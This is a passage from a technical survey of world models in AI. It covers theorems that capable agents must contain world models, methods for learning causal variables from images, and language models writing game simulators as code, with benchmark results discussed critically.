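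An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.1, it may switch anywhere between a 45 and a 55 percent chance of rain, so a switch at q = 0.375 shows only that p is between 12 and 28 percent. Halving the limit on regret narrows the range for p to between 16 and 24 percent. Weak causal links can go undetected within such margins.

The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of those interventions. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers deciding whether to carry an umbrella but not deciding whether to give a patient a drug. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but they haven't proved it. They also exclude a few finely tuned worlds, such as those where a variable affects how much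 the utility varies but not its average.

The agent is told which shift has occurred. This strengthens the result, because an agent that had to work out the shift itself would need at least as much knowledge. The theorem also implies that if the training data aren't enough to determine which variable causes which, no learning algorithm can produce an agent that copes with all these shifts.

### Transition probabilities from multi-step goals

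*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world fixed and varies the agent's goals. The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. An action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, and the agent can reach every state from every other. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities.

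A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is a true transition probability and p̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then:

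`|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )`

A robot arm that succeeds in 70 percent of its tries at stacking block A on block B can illustrate how the recovery works. We don't know this figure, but we can give the arm's controller a goal that involves ten tries. The controller can meet the goal either by moving the arm left first and then succeeding at most k times, or by moving it right first and then succeeding more than k times.

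| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

We increase k until the controller first moves left, which here happens at k = 7. The estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. We need only the first move, so the arm never has to make the ten tries. Even a controller that isn't very good must switch at the same point if its failure rate is below 0.38, because a wrong move at k = 6 or k = 7 would give it at most 62 percent of the best available chance.

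More tries give a better estimate. Each try adds two subgoals (getting back to the starting state to try again, and the required result), and the first move adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For p = 0.7, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | Tries | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
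| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must reveal a fairly accurate model if it does so for long enough goals. But the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an action causes harm once in a thousand times. At depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may act as if the harm were impossible. To guarantee an estimate within 10 percent of the true value, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 222,000.

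Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the recovered model's average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

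However, these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from their choices alone. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would form one, so that claim rests only on the proof.

Short-sighted agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, even optimal choices do not bound any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal. For example, if every action had the same chance of success, any choice would be optimal, whether that chance was 1 percent or 99 percent.

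### What kind of model the theorems establish

The proof uses only the agent's behaviour, so it applies equally to any mechanism that produces that behaviour. A gigantic table listing the right first move for every goal would also "contain" the transition probabilities, though nothing in it would represent blocks or success rates. No real agent could store such a table for long goals, so a real agent must compress the information somehow. But the theorem doesn't establish that the information is in one place, that a person can read it, or that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it in any particular way.

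They also conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because these determine its actions. That seems too strong if it means the activations at any one moment. The procedure combines the agent's responses to many goals, and each response reveals very little. The agent's parameters must contain the information, but its activations while it pursues a single goal need not contain all of it, and a probe might fail to find it there.

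The extraction procedure could still be very useful, because it would turn an emergent world model into an explicit one, a table of probabilities that anyone can read. Richens and colleagues suggest using it to help people oversee agents that know more about their environment than their overseers do. But whoever runs the procedure has to name the states and express the goals in terms of them, so it has the same labelling problem as a probe. Their test world has only 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, far fewer than the taxi problem. The table also describes the real world only if the agent is competent. If the agent acts on false beliefs, the procedure may return those beliefs, and nothing in the table would show that they were wrong.

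The theorem doesn't cover most of the networks discussed so far. Othello-GPT takes no goal as input, and the taxi networks accept only a single destination. The theorem is more relevant to Brooks's position, and Richens and colleagues present it partly as a reply to him. It rules out a fully general agent whose behaviour contains no information about how the world works. But a robot that does only a few jobs doesn't have to meet goals of every kind, so the partial models that Brooks allowed may be enough.

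### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because a controller for the robot arm that tosses a coin between left and right succeeds half the time. This is always at least half the best possible chance, so the controller meets the condition at δ = 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the arm. For p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, the maximum error is 0.11 in Cifuentes's theorem, compared with 0.07 in the original.

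Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals. The two options in the fifty-try goal cover about 10¹⁵ possible sequences of success and failure, but his stronger version needs only goals that combine two sequences.

Agents in the real world rarely see the whole state, and Richens and colleagues left open what such agents must learn about the parts they can't see. Cifuentes also extends the result to these cases. Goyal and Yadav take a different approach in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume the environment can return to its starting point, so an experimenter can recreate the same history and query the agent again. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, and show that approximate resets add only a small error. This approach suits a simulator or a game better than a hospital. The original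 theorem also excludes irreversible events, such as a patient's death, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

### From competence to reliability

The theorems also imply that if the model recovered from an agent is less accurate than the formula allows, the agent must exceed the stated failure rate on at least one goal. In a world without chance, where every transition probability is 0 or 1, the formula allows no error. If an agent's choices there imply that a nonexistent street exists, the agent is certain to fail at some goal that a better agent is certain to achieve. The taxi networks' failures after detours fit this pattern, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But the goal at which an agent fails might be one that nobody would ever set, so an error in the model doesn't show how often the agent will fail in practice.

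An agent with an accurate transition model can still fail under distribution shift. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities don't generally reveal which of two variables in the same state causes the other. An agent can meet every goal in a fixed world without knowing this, but may need to know it once somebody intervenes on one of the variables. Coping with new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

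The theorems support part of Marcus's first premise, since they show that consistently competent behaviour requires the information in a world model. They don't support his further claim that the system must be able to look up that information. They also can't establish that a system is reliable, because they assume it is. Anyone using the 2025 theorem to show that an agent has an accurate model must first know that the agent meets a minimum standard on every relevant goal, which is already a claim about its worst-case performance.

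Richens and Everitt also prove a converse result, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions. But the agent still has to use the model, and language models often failed to use the word grids that probes could decode from their activations.

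## Learning causal variables from data

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough interventions must have learned a causal model, but their proof doesn't show how to learn one from data. Traditionally, people choose the variables of a causal model, such as air pressure and rain, and often draw the arrows between them too. Some researchers want a network to find both the variables and the arrows in raw data such as camera images, so that people supply only the general form of the model. The main difficulty is that many causal models can fit the same data perfectly.

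### Three levels of causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what one observation reveals about another. His example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what happens if somebody changes something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

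*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

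| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, compared with 32% of those who didn't take it |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, compared with 40% if nobody did |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who died without it, how many would it have saved? | 2% |

A network trained to predict survival from these patients' records would correctly learn that people who took the drug usually lived. But if the hospital then gave the drug to everyone, survival would fall from 44 to 25 percent.

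### Opposite arrows that fit the same data

In the drug example, we know how the data came about. Usually we have only the data, and these can leave even the direction of an arrow open. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the example of storks and human births, which are correlated across Europe. Let S be the number of storks in a country and B its birth rate, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.6. If U and V are independent standard normal variables, two possible models are:

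`storks bring babies:    S = U,  B = 0.6 S + 0.8 V`

`babies attract storks:  B = U,  S = 0.6 B + 0.8 V`

Both models produce the same distribution of storks and births, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only if somebody intervenes. If we raise the number of storks to 2, the average birth rate rises to 1.2 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second. A third model, in which economic development drives both storks and births, also fits the data.

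A lack of correlation doesn't settle the matter either. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that we can describe with four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Treating every patient would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, even though treated and untreated patients currently recover at the same rate.

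Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are the normal case. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, there would be zero probability that data from a lower level were enough to answer every question at a higher one. The gap between association and intervention exists for every causal model, since there is always another model that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021) use topology to reach a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, showing that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager", or negligibly small, set of models.

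Causal inference is still possible under the theorem if we make further assumptions. For example, if B is a curved function of S plus independent noise, usually no model of the same form fits in the opposite direction. Schölkopf and colleagues note that straight lines with normally distributed noise, as in the stork models, are an exception. Inferring the direction this way works only if the real process adds noise as assumed.

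The theorem is also about data, not networks. It shows that passive observations alone can't establish causal facts, however well a network predicts those observations. MuZero had data from interventions because it chose its own moves and saw the results. A language model learns only by predicting text, but much of that text reports what happened when people intervened, including in drug trials, so the theorem doesn't rule out language models learning causal facts.

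### Learning the variables as well as the arrows

Storks and births are at least variables that somebody has already chosen and measured. A camera records only pixels, and it makes little sense to ask whether one pixel causes another. In causal representation learning, as Schölkopf and colleagues describe it, the learner assumes that unseen variables z produce each observation x:

`x = g(z₁, ..., zₙ)`

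`zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, uᵢ)`

The function g turns the variables into an image, much as a camera turns the positions of objects into pixels. Each function fᵢ is a mechanism that sets one variable from its direct causes and a noise term uᵢ, which covers all other influences. The learner is given only x and has to infer g, the variables and the mechanisms.

People supply the assumption that the world consists of separate variables with separate mechanisms. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, changing one mechanism should leave the others unchanged, and knowing one should reveal nothing about the others. They also expect small changes in the world to affect only a few mechanisms. In one of their illustrations, moving a finger makes a cube fall. Many pixels change, but the causal model needs an intervention only on the finger's position.

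If these assumptions are right, the model should work better under distribution shift. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitudes differ between the two countries, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A rule for predicting temperature from altitude should therefore carry over, while a rule for predicting altitude from temperature may not. A model that stores this mechanism separately could keep it and relearn only the altitudes.

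### Two sets of variables for the same images

A method can learn the right variables only if the data determine them. A model is identifiable if any other model that could have produced the data differs from it only in harmless ways, such as the order or units of its variables.

Suppose a camera photographs a lamp. Its brightness z₁ and height z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

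`w₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2`

`w₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2`

These are also independent standard normal variables. We can calculate the brightness and height from them, so a network can produce exactly the same images from w as from z. Any other angle would work too, so there are infinitely many solutions, and more photographs of the same kind wouldn't rule any of them out. But w₁ mixes brightness and height in a way that nobody would choose.

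An intervention can settle it. Somebody turns up the brightness by 2 and leaves the height alone:

| | Brightness z₁ | Height z₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

Only one of the true variables changes, but both rotated ones change by about 1.41. A learner that assumes each intervention changes a single variable will therefore choose brightness and height.

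The result depends entirely on that assumption. If a lamp were designed to brighten whenever it was raised, one push might increase both brightness and height by 1.41. Then w₁ would rise by 2 and w₂ would stay the same, so the learner would choose the mixture. The learner can't tell from the images which kind of push somebody made.

### What researchers have proved

The main identifiability results assume different kinds of data. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) consider the simplest case, where the mechanisms and g are all linear. They prove that one intervention on each variable is enough to identify the model. If even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. So even in this case, identifying a model with 50 hidden variables takes 50 kinds of experiment.

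Other work on single-variable interventions relaxes the assumption about g. Buchholz and colleagues let g be nonlinear but still require linear mechanisms with normally distributed noise. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) also relies on interventions, and von Kügelgen and colleagues have worked on the same family of methods.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) allows nonlinear mechanisms and any causal graph without loops. Its data are pairs of images from before and after a random intervention, with no labels for which variable changed. Everything the intervention doesn't affect must stay exactly the same, including the noise. Ahuja and colleagues therefore class such pairs as counterfactual data, the highest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, because they show the same situation with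 and without the intervention.

A third approach uses sequences in time. CITRIS, a method by Lippe and colleagues, assumes that causes act only from one time step to the next, and requires a record of which variables were intervened on at each step. It could suit a robot that records its own actions, provided its designers know which variable each action changes.

| Approach | Data | Main assumptions |
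|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | One intervention on each variable | Linear mechanisms and linear g |
| Buchholz and colleagues | One intervention on each variable | Linear mechanisms with normal noise, and no randomness in g |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Images before and after unlabelled interventions | Each intervention hits at most one variable and cuts it off from its usual causes, and the other noise stays the same |
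| CITRIS | Sequences with labelled interventions | No effects within a single time step, and mechanisms that stay the same over time |

### How one algorithm works

Brehmer and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm and tested it on simulated images of a robot arm that presses buttons to switch on lights, some of which affect other lights. A simplified version with two lights shows how it works. Let e₁ and e₂ be the noise terms:

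`first light:   z₁ = e₁`

`second light:  z₂ = 0.5 z₁ + e₂`

| | z₁ | z₂ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| After setting the first light to 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| After setting the second light to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Setting the first light to 3 changes both lights in the picture, but only one noise value. In the last row, 1.5 is the noise that would have produced a brightness of 2 without the intervention. So although effects spread from light to light, we can always tell from the noise values where the change began.

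The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. An encoder network turns each image in a pair into a list of noise values, one for each variable.
2. The algorithm compares the two lists. The more a value differs, the more probable it considers an intervention on that variable.
3. It makes all the other noise values the same before and after.
4. A second network turns the noise values into the causal variables.
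5. A decoder network reconstructs both images from the noise values.
6. Training adjusts all the networks together, so that the reconstructions match the images and the values fit the assumptions about interventions.

The arrow between the lights comes from the fourth step. An intervention on the second light sets its brightness at random, regardless of the first light. The noise value after the intervention is this brightness minus 0.5 z₁, so it tends to be lower when the first light is bright. To recover a brightness that doesn't depend on the first light, the network has to add 0.5 z₁ back, and in this way it learns how strongly the first light affects the second. After training, another procedure works out the graph by testing which variables depend on which noise values.

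On the robot images, the algorithm scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the true variables, compared with 0.34 for a similar method that assumed the variables were independent. It also recovered every arrow in the causal graph, while the other method's graph had five errors.

The results worsened with more than about ten variables. The algorithm also had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, because the theorem assumes continuous variables. Brehmer and colleagues call the setting "far from practical", partly because all the other noise is unlikely to stay the same between two frames of a real video. In biology, such pairs of observations are often impossible to collect, since measuring the RNA in a single cell normally destroys the cell.

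### A test on a real optical system

Most tests of these methods use simulated data, often generated to match a method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a physical test that should have been easy. Their device is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so the researchers know all five values for every image. An ordinary neural network trained with those values could recover all five from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

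They tested one method from each of three families, and chose the settings to fit each method's assumptions about the variables. They also ran each method on images from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel. The table shows the results for the method of Buchholz and colleagues and for CITRIS.

| Method | Measure | Perfect score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Correlation with the true variables | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
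| Buchholz and colleagues | Errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | R² with the matching variable | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with a different variable | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The method of Buchholz and colleagues worked fairly well on simulated images but failed on the real ones, where each run produced a very different graph. Its theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but in the real tunnel the light flickers and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to such noise. This seems the best explanation, since the simulated and real images differ in little else.

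CITRIS failed in both conditions, so real-world noise can't be the main reason. The researchers left out a step from the original work, which used the true variables to choose between trained versions of the model. Leaving out this step was reasonable because nobody would have those variables in practice, but it may have made CITRIS perform worse than in its original tests.

The third method, by Yao and colleagues, looks for what several kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the colour of the light from the camera and the light sensors. But it couldn't recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though those sensors report the angles almost directly. The failure was in the part of the method that processes the images. One likely reason is that the amount of light passing through the filters depends mainly on the difference between their angles, so filters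 at 10 and 40 degrees dim the light about as much as filters at 50 and 80. The individual angles show up only in faint reflections around the edge of the image.

Gamella and colleagues first reproduced the methods' original experiments on synthetic data, and they searched widely for good training settings, so a simple mistake is unlikely to explain all the failures. But they tested only one method per family, chosen partly because its code was available. They also can't rule out that different networks or more data would have helped. The test doesn't show whether real causes follow the assumed kind of causal model, because a computer generated the causal relations between the five settings.

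### Newer methods and real data

Newer methods do much better in simulation. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) presents a method whose variables correlate with the true ones at about 0.95 on synthetic data, compared with 0.47 and 0.76 for two earlier methods. On real data, the paper tests the method's forecasts but not whether it found the right variables. Good forecasts are weak evidence that it did, since the rotated variables in the lamp example would predict just as well.

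Applications in biology have the same problem. Squires and colleagues applied their method to RNA measurements from single cells, but nobody knows the true hidden variables in a cell, so the result can't be checked against them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) still uses controlled datasets because the true causal factors are difficult to obtain for real ones. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of scenes before and after an action, uses photo-realistic simulations, which are harder than simple shapes but still synthetic.

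Causal relationships are easier to infer when the variables have already been measured. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results for a network that infers causal graphs from measured variables instead of images. The network was trained only on synthetic data but also performed well on data from the Causal Chambers, the family of devices that includes the light tunnel. The comparison with image-based methods is rough because the tasks and scores differ, but it suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in getting from pixels to variables.

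### How far this is a middle route

This broadly resembles what Marcus asked for, in that people supply a framework for causality and the system learns the rest. The framework specifies much less than Cyc's millions of rules, and is closer to the assumptions about space and time that helped a network learn Newtonian forces.

If the learning succeeds, people can read part of the result. The graph shows which variables affect which, so an engineer could check whether the model wrongly includes an arrow from the barometer to the rain. The variables have no names, but people can often work out what they represent by changing one at a time and looking at the reconstructed image. When Brehmer and colleagues varied one learned variable on its own, only the robot arm moved, but when they treated the same change as an intervention, lights came on as well. The mechanisms and the function g are usually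 still neural networks, so people can't read exactly how the variables affect each other.

Making the graph explicit from the start can also make training harder. Brehmer and colleagues tried a version of their algorithm that represented the graph explicitly during training. It worked on simple problems but tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, because it had to learn the variables and the arrows at the same time, and each depends on the other. They got better results by keeping the causal structure implicit in a neural network and extracting the graph afterwards.

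People can check some of the assumptions from the images, for example by photographing the tunnel twice with the same settings to see whether the camera adds noise. But to check that each intervention changed only one variable, they need knowledge from outside the data, because the method is meant to learn what counts as one variable.

A model may learn the wrong causal variables if its designers are mistaken about what an intervention changes. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and also slows the heart, but the designers assume that it changes only one thing. The model may then combine blood pressure and heart rate into a single variable. Its predictions could be accurate as long as doctors use only that drug, but fail when they introduce another that slows the heart without affecting blood pressure. Engineers could catch this error by keeping the results of some interventions out of the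 training data and testing whether the model predicts them. They wouldn't need to know the true variables, but someone would need to have tried a drug that separates the two effects.

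## World models written as code by language models

People can usually read only part of a learned causal model. If the world model is an ordinary computer program, they can read all of it, and language models can now write such programs. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of an environment, examples of what happened in it, or both.
2. It writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
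3. Ordinary software runs the program on the recorded examples, and the language model repairs it where the results differ.
4. A conventional planner uses the finished program to search for good actions.

Language models can write explicit world models that people would otherwise write by hand. In an early example from 2023, Lin Guan and colleagues had a language model write planning files that give the preconditions and effects of actions, like those of the blocks world. Later systems mostly write Python. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) says that code is fast, has exact syntax and behaves in interpretable ways, but that code alone often fails to cover everything that happens in an environment.

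### From a rulebook to a working program

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes et al., 2025) describes a system from Google DeepMind that learns new games this way. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules in English and the records of five games played with random moves. It then writes functions that list the legal moves, compute the effect of a move, detect when the game has ended and give the score.

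Software turns every recorded move into tests. In Connect Four, a test might supply a board with two discs in column 3, play column 3 again and check that the new disc lands on top of them. If the program overwrites the bottom disc, the test fails, and Gemini gets the error message and writes a new version. The system keeps the old versions and tends to repair one that passes many tests or that it has seldom tried to repair, so it can return to an earlier version when a repair doesn't help. It stops when every test passes or after about 500 attempts. Connect Four took 2 calls to Gemini on average, a newly invented chess variant about 5, and backgammon about 17.

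The planner then tries 1,000 lines of play inside the program before each move. This resembles AlphaZero's search but uses no network trained on the game. To judge a new position, the planner usually finishes the game from there ten times with random moves and averages the results.

Gemini also played against this system by choosing moves directly, using the same rules and example games. The players didn't get a list of legal moves, and an illegal move forfeited the game. The table covers the five games without hidden information, with 100 matches as first player and 100 as second. The last column gives results for a similar planner that searched the game's real code.

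| Game | Wins against Gemini (of 200) | Wins by forfeit | Won / lost against the planner with the real rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 | 0% / 0% |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% / 51.5% |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 62.5% / 37.5% |
| New chess variant | 200 | 189 | 33.5% / 30% |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% / 92.5% |

The results for Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are good evidence that Gemini plays better through a program and a planner than by choosing moves itself. The chess and backgammon results are harder to interpret because Gemini forfeited nearly all of those games. Chess has 5,555 possible actions and backgammon has 1,352, compared with 36 or fewer in the other three games, so Gemini may often have failed to express a move correctly. Giving Gemini a list of legal moves might have prevented most of the forfeits.

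On 10,000 new transitions, the generated programs were perfect for four of the games and 99.93 percent accurate for backgammon. But the planner using the generated programs lost more than 90 percent of its backgammon games to the planner using the real rules. Lehrach and colleagues don't explain these losses, and they describe the two planners as similarly good in every game, which their own backgammon figures contradict.

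Card games are harder because the program also has to infer which hidden cards fit what a player has seen. In gin rummy, the programs still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls. They beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited at least 99 percent of the games. Against the planner with the real rules, the programs led to a forfeit in 94 percent of games and scored slightly worse than an opponent who moved at random. The paper's headline result, that the method beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, therefore includes gin rummy even though the method hadn't learned its rules.

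### A rule that the tests never reach

A program can also pass every test and still be wrong. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a rule to the chess variant from the DeepMind paper. If both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more material wins. This rule decides only about 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. Aguilar Martín left it out of the description given to GPT-5.4 mini to see whether the tests would expose the omission.

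If the tests come from N random games, the chance that the rule decides none of them is:

`(1 − 0.025)^N`

That is 88 percent for 5 games, the number that Lehrach and colleagues used, and 36 percent for 40 games. It falls to 1 percent at about 180 games.

Nine of 20 attempts produced a program that passed every test, and in all nine cases the rule had never come up in the sample. These programs scored 34.5 percent of the points against a planner with the real rules (counting draws as half), compared with 47.1 percent for programs written from the full description. A planner that doesn't know the rule has no reason to avoid being a piece down as move 100 approaches.

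Even with more examples, including some that showed the rule in action, the language model did not work out the rule. When Aguilar Martín withheld the description of the chess variant entirely, none of the programs passed the tests. He concludes that these models translate rules they are given and don't infer missing ones. This is a single-author preprint that tested only language models from the GPT-5 family, so a stronger model might do better. If his conclusion holds more widely, such a system falls short of the highest level in Chu and colleagues' scheme, which requires a system to gather new evidence and revise its own world model when its predictions fail.

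Better tests help more. In a small game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty program passed tests from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault. This remedy is easy in a game, where a trusted planner can use the real rules, but harder in a domain where the generated program is the only model.

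### Programs that run but describe a different situation

Board games have rulebooks, so people can agree on what the program should do. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the descriptions leave more room for interpretation. Its benchmark has 44 scenarios: 10 toy problems for checking the scoring method, 9 simple games, 11 practical situations and 14 that depend on cultural norms. Five language models had to turn the descriptions of the games and situations into formal models that specify the players, states, actions, probabilities and what each player can observe.

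The researchers had written reference world models by hand for the nine games. Each language model tried each game three times, which gave 135 world models. All but one passed a mechanical audit, which checks, for example, whether the model runs and whether the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. But only 28 of the 134 that passed matched the reference exactly, and the mean F1 score was 0.366.

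F1 combines two measures. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference also contains:

`F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)`

Suppose a reference has 10 transitions, and a generated model has 40, of which 8 are in the reference. Its coverage is 0.8 and its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.32. The ordinary average would be 0.5, but F1 stays low if either measure is low, so a model can't get a good score by including every possible transition. The actual comparison first matches players, states and actions that have different names in the two models, then compares the models up to three steps from the start, including their probabilities.

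| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

On average, the generated models leave out more than half of the reference, as measured by coverage. Djaffal and colleagues still conclude that the language models mostly add structure and seldom miss it, because coverage is higher than precision in every row.

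Some mismatches are plainly errors. In one game, Claude Opus 5 allowed bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the reference has only two bid levels and the case explicitly ruled out invented amounts. The resulting model had 101 states and an F1 of 0.04. A planner using it could choose a strategy that doesn't exist in the real game.

Other mismatches may be legitimate choices. In the blocks world, one person might treat stacking a block as a single action, while another separates picking it up from putting it down. Both models allow the same towers, but their states and transitions would not match exactly. The researchers wrote the candidate models for the toy problems themselves, yet three of the ten scored only between 0.68 and 0.78, because they and the references split the situation into steps of different sizes. The comparison method affects the scores even more. The same game models had a mean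 F1 of about 0.72 under a looser method, which compares the features of two models without aligning their whole structure.

An F1 of 0.366 doesn't mean that about two thirds of the content is wrong. A more useful test would be whether a planner makes the same decisions with the generated model as with the reference, but the evaluation didn't include one. The language models' reasoning was also switched off for the games, which may have lowered the scores.

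The variation between attempts is harder to excuse. All three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, even though the prompts were identical. In the practical situations, 10 of Claude's 11 valid world models included chance events, compared with 1 of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If an engineer used these world models to estimate the probability of an accident, the estimate could depend on which language model wrote them. Marcus suspected that Cyc was brittle because its answers depended on how people mapped a situation onto its symbols. Language models now do this mapping quickly, but the answers still depend on it.

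### State kept outside the network

A language model can also use explicit records without writing a complete program. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, runs tools and stores information between calls. Such an agent can keep and consult a map, notes or a simulator outside the language model. The world model then belongs to the whole system, and people can inspect it.

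A simulator can compute what happens next without the language model, but the agent has to update notes and maps itself. Even correct notes have no effect if the agent doesn't use them when choosing its next action. Language models similarly encoded word grids but often failed to use them.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can keep such a record correct over a long story. In its main example, a courier brings a card to a gate, and a guard uses it to open the gate. The language model has to use software tools to record not only the open gate but also the events that led to it, including the handover of the card, which the story only implies. The benchmark gives separate scores for completion and relations. Completion is mostly the share of required events and objects that the model recorded properly, and relations is the share of requirements about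 cause, order and timing that it met.

Every story has three versions. The easy version supplies the types of object, the objects themselves and what they can do. In the hard version, the language model must define what the objects can do, and in the extreme version it starts with only a map. Across the nine stories that all eight models attempted, average scores ranged from 69 to 81 percent for completion and from 51 to 74 percent for relations. Scores fell as the benchmark supplied less structure and as each story went on. The models met 68 percent of the causal requirements in the easy version but 36 percent in the extreme one.

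The benchmark uses another language model to judge whether an event took place, and that model can make mistakes. The eight models tested didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol or any version of Claude. Even so, the decline suggests that these models depend heavily on structure that someone else has prepared. Running DeepSeek's model in a different harness made almost no difference.

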